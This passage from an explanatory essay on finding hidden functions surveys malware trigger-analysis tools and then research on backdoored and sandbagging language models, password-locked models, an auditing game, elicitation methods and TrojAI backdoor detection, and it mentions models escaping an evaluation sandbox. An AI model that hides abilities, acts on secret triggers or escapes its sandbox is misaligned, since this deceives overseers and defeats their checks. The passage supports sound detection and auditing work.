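2. The tool runs the program in a simulated computer but puts an unknown in place of each value from those inputs, as in algebra.
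3. At each branch that depends on an unknown, it writes down what would have to be true for the program to go one way or the other.
4. A solver, a program that finds values satisfying a formula, checks whether each path is possible and, if so, supplies an example.
5. The tool follows the possible paths to further branches, and runs the original program with the solver's values so that the analyst can watch what happens.

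Treating every instruction as algebra would be very slow, so MineSweeper does this only for instructions that depend on the unknowns, and the processor runs the rest normally. In tests by Brumley and colleagues, at most about one instruction in 20,000 depended on the unknowns. They tried the tool on four real programs.

| Program | What triggers it | Branches that depend on the trigger | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
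| NetSky, an e-mail worm | 26 February 2004, from 6 to 9 a.m. | 6 | 9 minutes |
| MyDoom, an e-mail worm | 1 and 3 February 2004 for attacks, 12 February for stopping | 11 | 28 minutes |
| Perfect Keylogger, which records keystrokes | A chosen phrase in a window's title | 2 | 2 minutes |
| TFN, a tool for flooding websites with traffic | Commands hidden in network messages | 14 | 21 minutes |

The analyst only needed to know what kind of input to look at, not the trigger's value or the payload. But the test was small and not fully automatic. MineSweeper was slow on the keylogger because a standard text-search function compares letters one at a time and creates a branch at each comparison. Brumley and colleagues had to replace that function with a summary of its effect. They also chose programs whose triggers were already documented, so they could confirm that MineSweeper had found every known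 trigger, but not how often it would miss an unknown one.

Malware authors can deliberately defeat the solver. For example, a program might compute a cryptographic hash (SHA-1) of its input and attack if the result equals a stored number. The program can check an input quickly, but the solver would have to reverse the hash to find one that matches, and SHA-1 was designed to make that infeasible. Brumley and colleagues suggest skipping the test and running the code it guards. The analyst then sees the payload, but does not learn which input triggers it or whether any input would.

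The number of paths is another obstacle. Each branch can double it, so twenty branches in a row can give over a million paths. MineSweeper tries new branches before returning to loops and gives up on formulas that take too long to solve, so full coverage is not guaranteed. Milani Comparetti and colleagues thought this kind of exploration required too much computation for a service that receives tens of thousands of samples a day.

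### Finding code that ran somewhere else

Their own system, Reanimator, presented in 2010, relies on the fact that malware authors copy code. A function that stays dormant in one sample may run in another. If analysts can isolate the function's code in a sample where it runs, they can search for that code in other samples, including those where it stays dormant.

Suppose a bot, a program that waits for commands from a remote server, receives the command "sniff". It opens a socket in a mode that captures all the traffic reaching the network card, checks each packet for the word "password", and saves what it finds. A sandbox rule detects the unusual mode and marks the system calls involved. Reanimator then traces the data backwards and forwards from those calls, collecting the instructions that prepared them and those that handled their results.

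Reanimator removes the routine that searches for "password" from this first collection because it is a general routine that harmless programs share. The instruction that writes to the log may be missing because it does not itself handle captured data, so Reanimator also adds any instruction that runs only if something already in the collection runs.

The finished model is a diagram of basic blocks and the jumps between them, with each block labelled by the kinds of instruction it contains, such as arithmetic or data transfer. A program matches if it shares a piece of the diagram with at least ten blocks. Renaming registers or inserting a few instructions therefore makes little difference. Christodorescu and colleagues' templates also tolerated such changes, but a person had to write each one. Reanimator needed handwritten rules only for nine behaviours visible in a sandbox, and it derived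 the code models itself.

Milani Comparetti and colleagues built ten models from four pieces of malware. They applied six of these, all from a single bot, to 14,761 other samples that were probably bots. The sandbox had recorded 163 of these samples sniffing network traffic, while Reanimator found sniffing code in 474. The sandbox had recorded 4 samples killing another program's process, typically an antivirus program, while Reanimator found code for this in 462. The search took about a quarter of a second per sample, and none of the ten models matched any of 1,949 ordinary Windows system files.

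Reanimator found 474 sniffing programs, all of which the sandbox had missed, but it recognised none of the 163 that had sniffed in the sandbox. Milani Comparetti and colleagues do not count the 163 misses as errors, because each model covers one way of writing the function and those samples evidently used others. That is fair as an assessment of the models, but an analyst relying on Reanimator to learn what a program can do would still have been wrong about 163 samples.

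A separate test on bots with available source code shows how sensitive the models are to form. When the researchers changed the compiler's settings, five of the six models lost less than 7% of their matches. The model for a short spam routine, only 37 lines long, fell from 135 matches to one under some settings. When they recompiled ten bots with Intel's compiler in place of Microsoft's, only one of the six models still matched anything. (A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and different compilers arrange the same program differently.)

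Reanimator also can't find a behaviour, such as a time bomb going off, until that behaviour has been observed in at least one sample. Milani Comparetti and colleagues therefore suggest first using a tool like MineSweeper, which could take half an hour to expose the payload in one sample, and then using Reanimator to search for that payload in thousands of others. Neither tool helps much if the malware author encrypts the payload with a key derived from the trigger, because without the trigger there is no readable code to run or search.

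### Same capabilities, different purposes

Anyone can buy Perfect Keylogger, one of MineSweeper's four test cases. Remote-administration tools raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. They let a company's technicians view an employee's screen, copy files and run commands, and a spy program needs the same capabilities. Instead of writing a spy program, an attacker may install an unmodified administration tool on a victim's computer and connect it to their own server. The program is the same, and so is *C*, so no analysis of the code can distinguish this attack from legitimate use.

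A sandbox would not distinguish the two cases either, because it would record the same actions in both. They differ in who controls the server and whether the person at the computer knows and has agreed. The same file therefore has a hidden function on the victim's computer but not on the employee's.

A list of capabilities is therefore evidence only alongside some idea of what the program is for. deps.dev, a Google site that publishes Capslock's results, lists twelve kinds of capability for one version of gRPC, a widely used library that lets programs call each other over a network. They include running other programs and executing arbitrary code. Capslock found fewer in the malicious function from 2022, which stood out because it was so small and had no legitimate need for them.

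A program that downloads its payload later poses a different problem. Pushdo contacts a list of internet addresses, then downloads and runs further components, including Cutwail, a program that sends spam. By the formula, Pushdo has the capability to send spam even before Cutwail arrives, because the server's reply is an input and some replies contain a spam program. But other replies contain other programs, so by the same reasoning Pushdo can do anything that the computer permits. The same is true of every legitimate program that installs its own updates, so a *C* this broad doesn't help an analyst decide anything.

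It is more useful to treat "download and run code" as one capability and to examine the payload as a separate program once it exists. Capslock similarly reports that a package can launch other programs, without predicting what they might do. Reanimator's results show the benefit of waiting for the payload. Among 77 Pushdo samples, the sandbox recorded only one sending spam, but the model of Cutwail's code matched 43. Reanimator searched the computer's memory at the end of each run, by which time the spam program had presumably arrived.

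### Whether capability rules are signatures too

A sceptic could call all this signature matching with better terminology. Ballenthin (2023), in slides for a talk on capa, describes its rules as expert knowledge that certain features, seen together, indicate a particular behaviour, which is much the same logic as an antivirus signature. Mandiant's documentation compares the rule format partly to Yara, a language for writing malware signatures. Capslock depends on a predefined list that maps library functions to capabilities, and Reanimator's models come from code that somebody has already observed performing the behaviour.

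The rules can also fail in the same way as signatures. capa's rule for creating a TCP socket requires the number 6, which selects the TCP protocol. But a programmer can pass 0 instead, which makes the system use the default protocol for that kind of socket, which is TCP. The program works as before, but the rule no longer matches. Mandiant has since extended the rule to cover programs that create sockets through Microsoft's .NET framework, much as antivirus companies add a signature for a new variant.

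The objection is right about how people make these rules, but a good rule applies more widely than the objection implies. The Chernobyl signature identifies one virus and its close relatives. A rule about sockets applies to any program that opens a connection in the usual way, including malware that nobody has seen before, because an ordinary program can reach the network only through the operating system. Virus writers can rearrange their own instructions, but they still have to use one of the limited number of ways the operating system provides. The rule also matches web browsers, so somebody still has to judge whether the capability is out of place.

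The rules do not generalise to kinds of function that nobody thought to list. For example, a login routine might accept any password if the user name is a certain string of 20 characters. It would open no files or connections that an ordinary login routine would not. Capslock would report the same capabilities with and without the line that adds this exception, so no new capability would trigger an alert. Google acknowledges in its documentation that deliberately hidden logic bugs are hard to catch even with careful human review, and that some trust in a package's authors is unavoidable.

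In *Dark Hazard* (2017), Pan, Wang and colleagues tried to get past this limit with HSOMiner, a tool that looks for signs of hiding in Android apps without assuming a particular trigger or payload. They noticed that a branch guarding a hidden operation usually differs from an ordinary one in three ways. Its condition depends on something outside the app, such as the time or the type of device. One side of the branch does something sensitive while the other does something innocuous. Finally, the condition has little to do with what follows. An ordinary app checks whether the camera is ready before taking a picture, whereas one of their examples checks whether an antivirus app is installed and, if not, collects the user's phone number and location.

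HSOMiner turns these observations into seven measurements of each branch. None is reliable alone, so a classifier trained on known examples combines them. On a small set of 213 apps with hidden operations and 213 without, 98% of the branches HSOMiner flagged really hid something (precision), and it found 94.4% of the hidden operations (recall). Pan and colleagues then scanned 338,354 apps and flagged 63,372, nearly one in five. They checked 125 of the flagged apps by hand and judged all but two to be correct. Of the flagged apps, 1,773 used hiding techniques that nobody had reported before, which a list of known triggers would have missed.

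Nobody knows how many hidden operations the scan missed, because the unflagged apps weren't checked. An app can also be correctly flagged without being malicious. Many games, for instance, refuse to run on a simulated phone. HSOMiner also still needs a list, although a broad one, of Android functions that could harm the user. It starts from calls to these functions and works backwards to the branches that control them. The login routine with the secret user name makes no such call after its test, so HSOMiner would never examine that branch.

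## What counts as a capability in a neural network

capa and Capslock both turn a program into a list of things it can do, and an entry that does not fit the program's purpose gives an analyst a reason to look closer. Doing the same for a trained network would require three things to be true:

1. A hidden function is one of the model's capabilities.
2. Analysis can list the model's capabilities.
3. An unexpected entry on the list reveals the hidden function.

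All three held for the malicious start-up function that Capslock exposed. A hidden function in a language model is still a capability, but so is nearly everything else in the model, which undermines the rest of the argument.

### Ability, tendency and condition

A useful definition of capability for language models has to consider how reliably a model does something. For programs, capability was the set of actions that some input would produce. By that definition, all language models have the same capabilities, including one that has learned nothing, because a language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero and so could in principle produce any text in reply to any input.

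*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines capability informally. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across inputs representative of a task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt leads it to exhibit it, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not itself supply the ability. For example, a tester checking whether a model can translate French words may tell it to imitate a professional translator, but may not include a French-English dictionary in the prompt. If such a prompt exists but a developer or auditor does not know it, the capability is hidden from them.

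By this definition, any competent coding model possesses the ability to write insecure code. A lecturer who wants a login page with a deliberate flaw, for students to find, can get one from a clean model as easily as from a backdoored one. Let *x* be an ordinary coding request and *q* the probability that the reply contains a security flaw. Two quantities then need separating:

$$
\text{ability} = \max_{p \in R}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\,q(p, x)\,] \qquad\qquad \text{tendency under } c = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\,q(c, x)\,]
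$$

Here *p* is an instruction added to the request, *R* is the set of reasonable instructions, and *c* is a circumstance in which nobody asks for a flaw, such as a prompt that gives the year as 2024. 𝔼 is the average over requests. A backdoor raises the tendency under one particular *c* but leaves the ability, and the tendency under other circumstances, roughly unchanged. The trigger made Bullwinkel and colleagues' models write flawed programs far more often, but a clean model could have written any of those programs on request.

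A hidden function of this kind consists of an ability, a condition, and a tendency to use the ability unasked when the condition holds. The condition is the secret part, and a list of capabilities omits it because it records only the ability.

### Why a network yields no list

Analysts can list a program's capabilities from its requests to the operating system, but a neural network's weights make no such requests. The software that runs the network loads the weights, multiplies numbers and returns probabilities, so the capability analysis tool Capslock would report the same capabilities for it whichever weights it loaded.

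A network also has no readable branches. When some of a program's code doesn't run in a sandbox, an analyst can identify that code and read it. In a standard network, every input passes through the same sequence of multiplications. Some large models send each token through only part of the network, but each part handles many kinds of text. Single neurons may stay near zero on ordinary inputs, but the file contains no description of what would activate them or what effect that would have.

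The remaining option is to test the model and list what it can do. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the tester has not found the right prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability. They mention earlier work in which some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, so even an irrelevant detail about the user can change the measured ability.

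Testing lists too few capabilities, unlike Capslock, which lists too many. It is also unclear what should count as one capability. An operating system offers a limited number of calls, so a tool can check for each one. A model's abilities, however, can be described at many levels of detail, such as "writes code", "writes Python" and "writes Python login pages that accept a secret user name". Nobody could list every ability in enough detail to reveal a backdoor.

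### Classifiers, chat models and agents

How far the argument holds depends on the kind of model. An image classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes has only ten possible outputs, and its documentation lists them all. But the list is the same for a clean model and a backdoored one. If a sabotaged classifier labels a marked stop sign as a speed limit, it is using an output that it also needs for real speed limit signs. The list still helps, because it is short enough for an investigator to consider what might wrongly lead to each output. A chat model can write far too many different texts for anyone to do the same.

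With a chat model, nearly every harmful output also has an innocent use. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) compare a suspect model with a specially trained reference. They planted four backdoors that illustrate the problem. One model quotes the villain Voldemort to users who express an obsessive love of Harry Potter, but not to those who only mention the books. Another turns romantic when a user reveals acute emotional distress. A third argues for redistributing wealth, but only if the prompt both claims a link to the federal government and asks for a policy position. Any chat model can quote a novel, write a love letter or defend redistribution, so none of these abilities would stand out in a list of what the model can do. The romantic replies, for example, are harmful because they go to users in acute distress.

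The argument is stronger if the payload contains information that a clean model could not have, such as the address of an attacker's server. A model that can supply that address without being given it almost certainly learned it from the attacker. But an investigator who doesn't know the address has no reason to test for it.

An agent is a language model combined with software that carries out the model's commands, which gives it something like system calls. The developer decides which tools the software offers, so an analyst can list them much as Capslock lists privileged operations. If the software only lets an agent read a calendar, no trigger can make the agent delete files, whatever its weights contain. Capability analysis works best in this case because the limit applies even to hidden functions that nobody has imagined.

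However, the limit applies to the software around the model and does not show whether the model has a backdoor. A hidden function can also use any permission that the agent needs for its ordinary work. A coding agent that may edit files and run commands already has the permissions needed to insert a flaw or fetch an attacker's program. Listing that agent's permissions is about as informative as observing that Pushdo can download and run code.

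The software also has to enforce the limit. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) cites an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity evaluation and reached part of Hugging Face's production systems. A list of those agents' capabilities based on their official permissions would have omitted their ability to do this.

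### When the ability itself is hidden

In all these cases, the ability is visible and only the condition is hidden. Sandbagging hides the ability as well. Suppose a model can plan cyberattacks but performs poorly whenever it seems to be taking a test. Testers would probably never hit a backdoor's trigger, but they would trigger this hidden function with every question. They could still miss it because the poor performance looks like ordinary incompetence.

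Crude sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can produce a score below chance. A model that can't answer any of the questions on a test with four options per question gets about 25% right by guessing, so a score far below that means it can identify enough of the right answers to avoid them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this check from forensic neuropsychology, where examiners use it on people who may be feigning an impairment. It reports that small language models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers, so the check missed them. Some larger models do score below chance. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, gave Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, an incentive to answer wrongly, and it scored 6.5% on a set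 of school science questions. But the check will miss a model that lowers its score only to the level of a weaker model.

Greenblatt and colleagues built models of this sort in 2024 to test elicitation, getting a model to show an ability that it does not show by default. They trained each model to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In programming, a model with 7 billion weights learned to write code as badly as one with 1 billion when the password was absent. The researchers could use the password to confirm that the ability was still there, then try to recover it without the password.

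Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration, repeated many times, was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. Doing the same on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole worked answer teaches the model more than a single letter does and is harder to memorise. Fine-tuning on demonstrations in one subject often recovered performance in others too, even when each subject had its own password.

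This method needs demonstrations from a person or model that can do the task well. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed far below its real ability, however many demonstrations it received. An auditor may therefore still underestimate a model whose hidden ability exceeds that of every available demonstrator.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to grade answers. The locked model attempts a problem, and training rewards it for a correct solution. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming, but it works only if the model sometimes succeeds at the start. Results were worse on competition mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model and so gave few correct solutions to reward. Training never recovered the performance of a model locked into producing random tokens.

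Fine-tuning may undo password locks easily only because fine-tuning created them. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with small models that learned the lock from the start of training. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, but it still worked. A more serious limitation is that a password is a simple rule, whereas a model that hides an ability for other reasons may do so in a way that depends on the whole context.

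These results do not carry over directly to backdoors, because an auditor cannot demonstrate a payload without knowing what it is. With a mathematics problem, everybody agrees on what a good answer is, so the auditor can demonstrate one. An auditor could guess that the payload was insecure code and train the model to write some, but a clean model would give the same result after the same training.

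### An auditing game

In the password experiments, the researchers knew which models they had locked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could identify sandbagging models without being told which they were. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, split into two teams. The red team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged. The blue team had to identify the sandbagging models and which of five tests they sandbagged on. It could compare each model with a small model that it knew did not sandbag, but not with the model the red team had made it from.

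In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The percentages below are the blue team's estimates of how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
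| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging only on hacking tasks that use tools | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but switches languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | A harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The percentages may be somewhat exaggerated, because a win required at least 90% on every sandbagging model and at most 50% on every harmless one.

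Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained it to match a weaker model's probabilities for each next token, so it made the mistakes that model would naturally make. One question asked how many musical instruments were in a list that included five trombones. With the password, Cedar correctly answered 11. Without it, Cedar listed the trombones as one item and answered 8, an ordinary mistake. Oak's "password" was the indentation of the list of available tools. It performed normally with two spaces and badly with the usual four. An auditor who never gave Oak any tools could not have found this condition.

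Prompting misled the blue team more than it helped. The team tried worked examples and sixteen alternative system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to underperform, reasoning that only a sandbagging model would improve for no good reason. Harmless models improved too, some of them more than Cedar. Probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, gave Cedar high scores for deception, but they also responded to double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to act on them.

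Training worked much better. The blue team fine-tuned a model on one correct solution to a task, taken from a stronger model, and measured the change in its score. This restored Cedar's hidden performance on every test where the team tried it. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, but Taylor and colleagues later found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points.

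That figure also shows why a large gain is ambiguous. Oak's password raises the same score by only 13 points, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than removing the lock. Harmless models also gained. Baobab improved by 10 points on a test of graduate-level science, and so did the clean comparison model on a reasoning test. On noughts and crosses, nearly every model reached almost 100%, because the opponent always plays the same way and a model can win by copying the moves in the demonstration.

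Neither of two less direct kinds of training worked on both models. The first was training on a demonstration from a different task, which an auditor might try without a solution to the task in question. A science demonstration raised Cedar's score on the hacking tasks by 17 points, but no demonstration from another task helped with Oak, which sandbagged on only one task. The second was training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had worked in some earlier studies but did not improve either model's score.

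Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A developer who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be can train it on good demonstrations and measure the result, without working out whether the earlier score came from deception or a poor prompt. An investigator looking for a hidden function has to determine which it was. The game involved one blue team and only two sandbagging models, both made from Llama 3.3, which is too few to estimate detection rates. A model that understood what was happening might perform well during training and keep sandbagging elsewhere, though these models had no reason to do so.

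### Disturbing the lock

Other methods try to break the suppression without showing the model any answers. Noise injection, which Tice and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds random numbers to the weights and tests the model again. Noise normally makes a model worse. If suppression is more fragile than the ability behind it, though, a little noise may damage the suppression first, and the score will rise. The measure is the improvement ratio:

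$$
\xi = \frac{\text{highest accuracy at any noise level}}{\text{accuracy without noise}}
$$

Tice and colleagues presented such a rise as a reliable sign of sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the method after their game, the ratio was typically about 2 for models that had just been told to underperform. It averaged 1.09 on the tasks where Cedar and Oak sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where models performed normally, a difference too small to distinguish sandbagging from normal performance in a single case. The method needs access to the weights and many repeated tests, but no correct demonstrations.

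Tan and colleagues worked on a single direction in the activations instead. Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running total, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. They recorded this total when a model was answering honestly and when it was sandbagging, took the average of each, and called the direction from one average to the other *v*. While the model was sandbagging, they then changed the total *h* at one layer:

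$$
h \;\longmapsto\; h + \left(t - h \cdot v\right) v
$$

The vector *v* has length 1, and *t* is the honest average's position along it. The edit sets the component of *h* along *v* to *t* and leaves the rest of *h* unchanged. Tan and colleagues predicted that it would work only at certain layers. Early layers write a signal along *v* that the model should sandbag, and a later layer uses this signal to determine the answer. Another layer can overwrite the edit if it comes too early, and the wrong answer is already fixed if it comes too late.

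The edit passed in 28 of 33 runs on models with 7 or 8 billion weights that had been prompted, fine-tuned or rewarded to sandbag. The median run closed 96% of the gap between the sandbagging score and the honest score. The edit failed in all 15 runs with a fourth kind of lock, based on circuit breaking, which is training that pushes a model's activations far from their normal values. In those models, the suppression was not confined to one direction.

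To calculate *v*, an auditor needs examples of the model answering honestly. If the model sandbags only when the prompt contains words like "evaluation in progress", the auditor can get these examples by leaving those words out. If the model is password-locked, getting them requires the password, which the auditor doesn't have. The edit is therefore more useful as evidence about how sandbagging works than as a ready-made test for it.

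A second technique in the same work unlocked even the circuit-broken models. Tan and colleagues stored the internal record that the model makes when it reads a password, then inserted it while the model processed a question without a password. This technique also needs a password, but not necessarily the right one. The true password was |DEPLOYMENT-7731|, but |DEPLOYMENT-0000| and |GALVANIZE-9137| worked just as well. They prove that inserting the record gives the same answer as typing the text into the prompt, so these models had learned to accept almost any string of that general form.

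In November 2026, Niyigaba and colleagues compared several methods on larger models and added their own. Their method targets attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another. They measured which heads' outputs rose and fell together across 400 questions and used this to group the heads. When a model sandbagged, heads became less closely linked to others in their group. This happened in all four models and with all four ways of forming the groups. The method switches off the heads that lost the most links, then uses a few correct answers to train a small correction for each one.

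The table shows accuracy on MMLU for models told to underperform. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer for it. The fine-tuning here changes only a small set of added weights.

| Model | No elicitation | Prefilling | Five examples in the prompt | Noise | Fine-tuning | Selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 24 billion weights | 24% | 31% | 16% | 33% | 65% | 71% |
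| Qwen3, 32 billion | 27% | 68% | 73% | 56% | 57% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 47% | 42% | 51% | 46% | 60% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 17% | 28% | 20% | 41% | 74% | 77% |

Only the two methods that train on correct answers substantially helped every model. Putting five examples in the prompt worked better than any other method on Qwen3 but made Mistral worse. An auditor who tried one quick method on one model could easily draw the wrong conclusion about both the method and the model.

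The ranking of methods changed again when the lock was in the weights. On two password-locked versions of Mistral, prefilling and examples in the prompt reached between 50% and 58% accuracy. The same fine-tuning reached 39% on one and 21% on the other, and noise reached about 16% on both. The weaker fine-tuning results may not contradict its earlier success, because these were multiple-choice questions, for which Greenblatt and colleagues had also needed far more demonstrations. The new method reached 52% on both versions without using the password. On circuit-broken versions, noise left accuracy at or near zero.

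No method worked on every kind of lock, and all of them start from a test that somebody chose. Haselhorst and colleagues point out that every existing check for sandbagging requires guessing which ability the model might be hiding. An auditor who suspects hidden hacking skill can look for it, and may well find it if good solutions are available to train on. An ability that nobody thought to test goes unrecorded, whether or not the model is concealing it.

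### Functions that appear only after adaptation

Even a perfect test of a downloaded model might find nothing, because some functions depend on what the user later does to the model. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built image models with a backdoor that stays inactive until a user adapts the model to a new task. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, there is no record of the attack outside the laboratory.

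A scan covers only the version of the model that was scanned. Developers seldom use a downloaded model unchanged. They fine-tune it, compress it, add their own instructions before every question or connect it to tools, and after any of these steps the earlier result no longer describes the system they are running. The organisation that publishes a model cannot test adaptations that do not exist yet, so the developers who make them have to repeat the tests on the version they intend to use, although they often have the least time and expertise to do so.

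## Comparing a suspect model with clean ones

Developers who adapt a model cannot list its hidden functions, but they can often compare it with other models. If a clean model has differently arranged weights or processes the same prompt differently, the difference is a clue that developers can find without guessing the trigger or the payload. Models also differ for reasons unrelated to hidden functions, so the value of the clue depends on the reference. An investigator may have only a collection of unrelated models labelled clean or backdoored. With more work, they can train a clean model to imitate the suspect. Ideally, they have the exact weights that the suspect started from.

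### Learning from labelled models

TrojAI, the IARPA programme on backdoor detection, has been the most thorough test of whether a detector can learn to recognise backdoored models from labelled examples. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, started it in 2020 and published the final report in January 2026. Research teams had to judge finished models without seeing the training data, because Reese and colleagues expected most organisations to get models from vendors or public repositories. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text classifiers, object detectors, agents in simulated worlds, malware detectors and finally, in 2024, language models.

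The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. For each round, the test team trained a set of clean and backdoored models and divided them into three parts. The team published the first part, with labels, for researchers to learn from. It kept the second on its own machines as the test, and used the third to check whether researchers had tuned their detectors to the test through repeated submissions. Researchers submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on the hidden models with no network connection, so no researcher could look at a test model or adjust a detector by hand. Later rounds released fewer labelled models, in some cases just one clean and one backdoored.

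For each model, a detector returned a probability *p* that it had a backdoor. NIST first scored these answers by cross-entropy, where *y* is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one:

$$
L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\bigr]
$$

Lower cross-entropy is better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. Calling a clean model backdoored with probability 0.9 gives a loss of 2.3, and doing so with probability 1 gives an infinite loss. Teams therefore spent a lot of time making their detectors output less extreme probabilities, which did not help them find backdoors. NIST eventually switched to AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

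Some weight-based detectors don't need labelled models, because they can compare the classes within a single classifier. An image classifier's last layer has one row of weights per class. If a trigger makes the network classify any image as a speed limit sign, that class has to accept the features of every other class as well as its own, so its row develops unusually many positive weights. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, a 2021 paper, reports that looking for such an outlier detected every backdoored model on commonly used datasets. But the effect depends on a single target class that accepts any input. A language model's last layer has one row per token, and a payload of many ordinary tokens may not make any one row stand out.

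A more general method simply treats every weight as a possible clue. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) starts from the question of whether a flat boundary can separate the weights of clean and backdoored models. In the version that Reese and colleagues describe, it works as follows:

1. Collect labelled models with the same architecture and write out each one's weights as a long list.
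2. Subtract the weights of a reference model and put each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's) on a common scale.
3. Train a simple classifier on each tensor alone, and keep the 25 tensors that best separate clean from backdoored models.
4. Within those tensors, compute an AUROC for every single weight, and keep the 1,000 weights whose AUROC is furthest from 0.5.
5. Fit a logistic regression to those 1,000 weights.

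For a new model, let *t* be the list of its 1,000 selected weights. The estimated probability of a backdoor is then

$$
p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot t+b)}}
$$

where *w* and *b* are the numbers fitted in the last step. The suspect model never has to run. The table gives the AUROC with and without the subtraction in step 2, and the best result by any other method.

| Round and task | Labelled models | No reference | Reference subtracted | Best other method |
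|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 144 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image recognition | 288 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 121 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, simulated agents | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 120 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, simulated agents | 222 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Subtracting a reference helped in three of the six rounds. Most of these models came from public pre-trained ones, so the subtraction removes what they inherited and leaves mainly what fine-tuning changed. Reese and colleagues say that a known source model makes detection significantly easier, so the test team trained models from scratch whenever it could.

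The method scored 0.96 on object detection in round 10 but did no better than chance in round 13. Another team, whose weight-based detector also failed in round 13, suspected that the wide variety of triggers had left inconsistent traces in the weights.

The method also assumes that a given position in the list means the same thing in every model. This is roughly true of models with a common ancestor but not of networks trained from scratch, so one variant discards position by sorting the numbers in each tensor by size. On models trained from scratch for a 2022 competition, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for networks that read handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for networks that read traffic signs. The results conflict for the fine-tuned models of round 11. Sorting left the overall score at 0.99, but in a separate comparison it lowered the scores of all three architectures,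 to between 0.80 and 0.94.

The sorted version scored up to 0.99 on small networks that classify pictures of clothing, even when the test models had a different trigger from the training models. This is the best evidence that backdoors share a trace that does not depend on the trigger, whereas an antivirus signature for one virus would not carry over to another.

### Why size and subject matter

Backdoors leave a fainter trace in the weights of larger networks. When another TrojAI team held the dataset and type of trigger fixed, its detector was less accurate on larger models. A small network needs most of its weights for its main task, so a backdoor has to change some of them noticeably, whereas a large network has spare capacity, and many tiny changes can add up to a strong backdoor. Larger models also give the detector more weights to consider, and with only 120 labelled examples, some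 of several million weights will correlate with the labels by chance. Reese and colleagues caution that architecture confounds the comparison, since some designs seem to show backdoors more clearly than others of similar size, but they still conclude that weight analysis works significantly less well on large, complex models.

That second team summarised each layer by simple statistics, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, and trained a classifier on those. The detector's performance depended heavily on the subject. Its AUROC was 0.99 in two malware-detection rounds and 0.72 in a third. In that third round its cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than if it had answered 0.5 for every model. This means the detector was often confidently wrong, which the low AUROC alone would not have revealed. The teams also found that techniques developed for images often failed on text and took substantial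 work to adapt.

Once trained, these detectors can screen large numbers of models quickly and with little computation. However, an attacker who knows which statistics a detector uses can try to keep them normal, and a high score gives the investigator a probability but no trigger to test. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models with weight analysis, then verifying the suspects with trigger inversion, which they call arguably the programme's most successful approach.

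The labelled collection is hard to build for a modern language model. Training hundreds of versions of a model with billions of weights is expensive, and the collection would have to include backdoors resembling whatever an attacker might have planted.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Activation-matched fine-tuning, which Haselhorst and colleagues introduced in 2026, needs one clean model and no examples of backdoors. The clean model, called the anchor, can come from a different model family than the suspect. The investigator fine-tunes the anchor to produce the same activations as the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two models still differ.

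Let *h*ₗ(*x*) be the residual stream after layer *l*, taken at the last token of prompt *x*. The suspect *s* stays fixed while training adjusts the weights *θ* of the reference *r* to minimise the average squared distance over the set *X* of ordinary prompts:

$$
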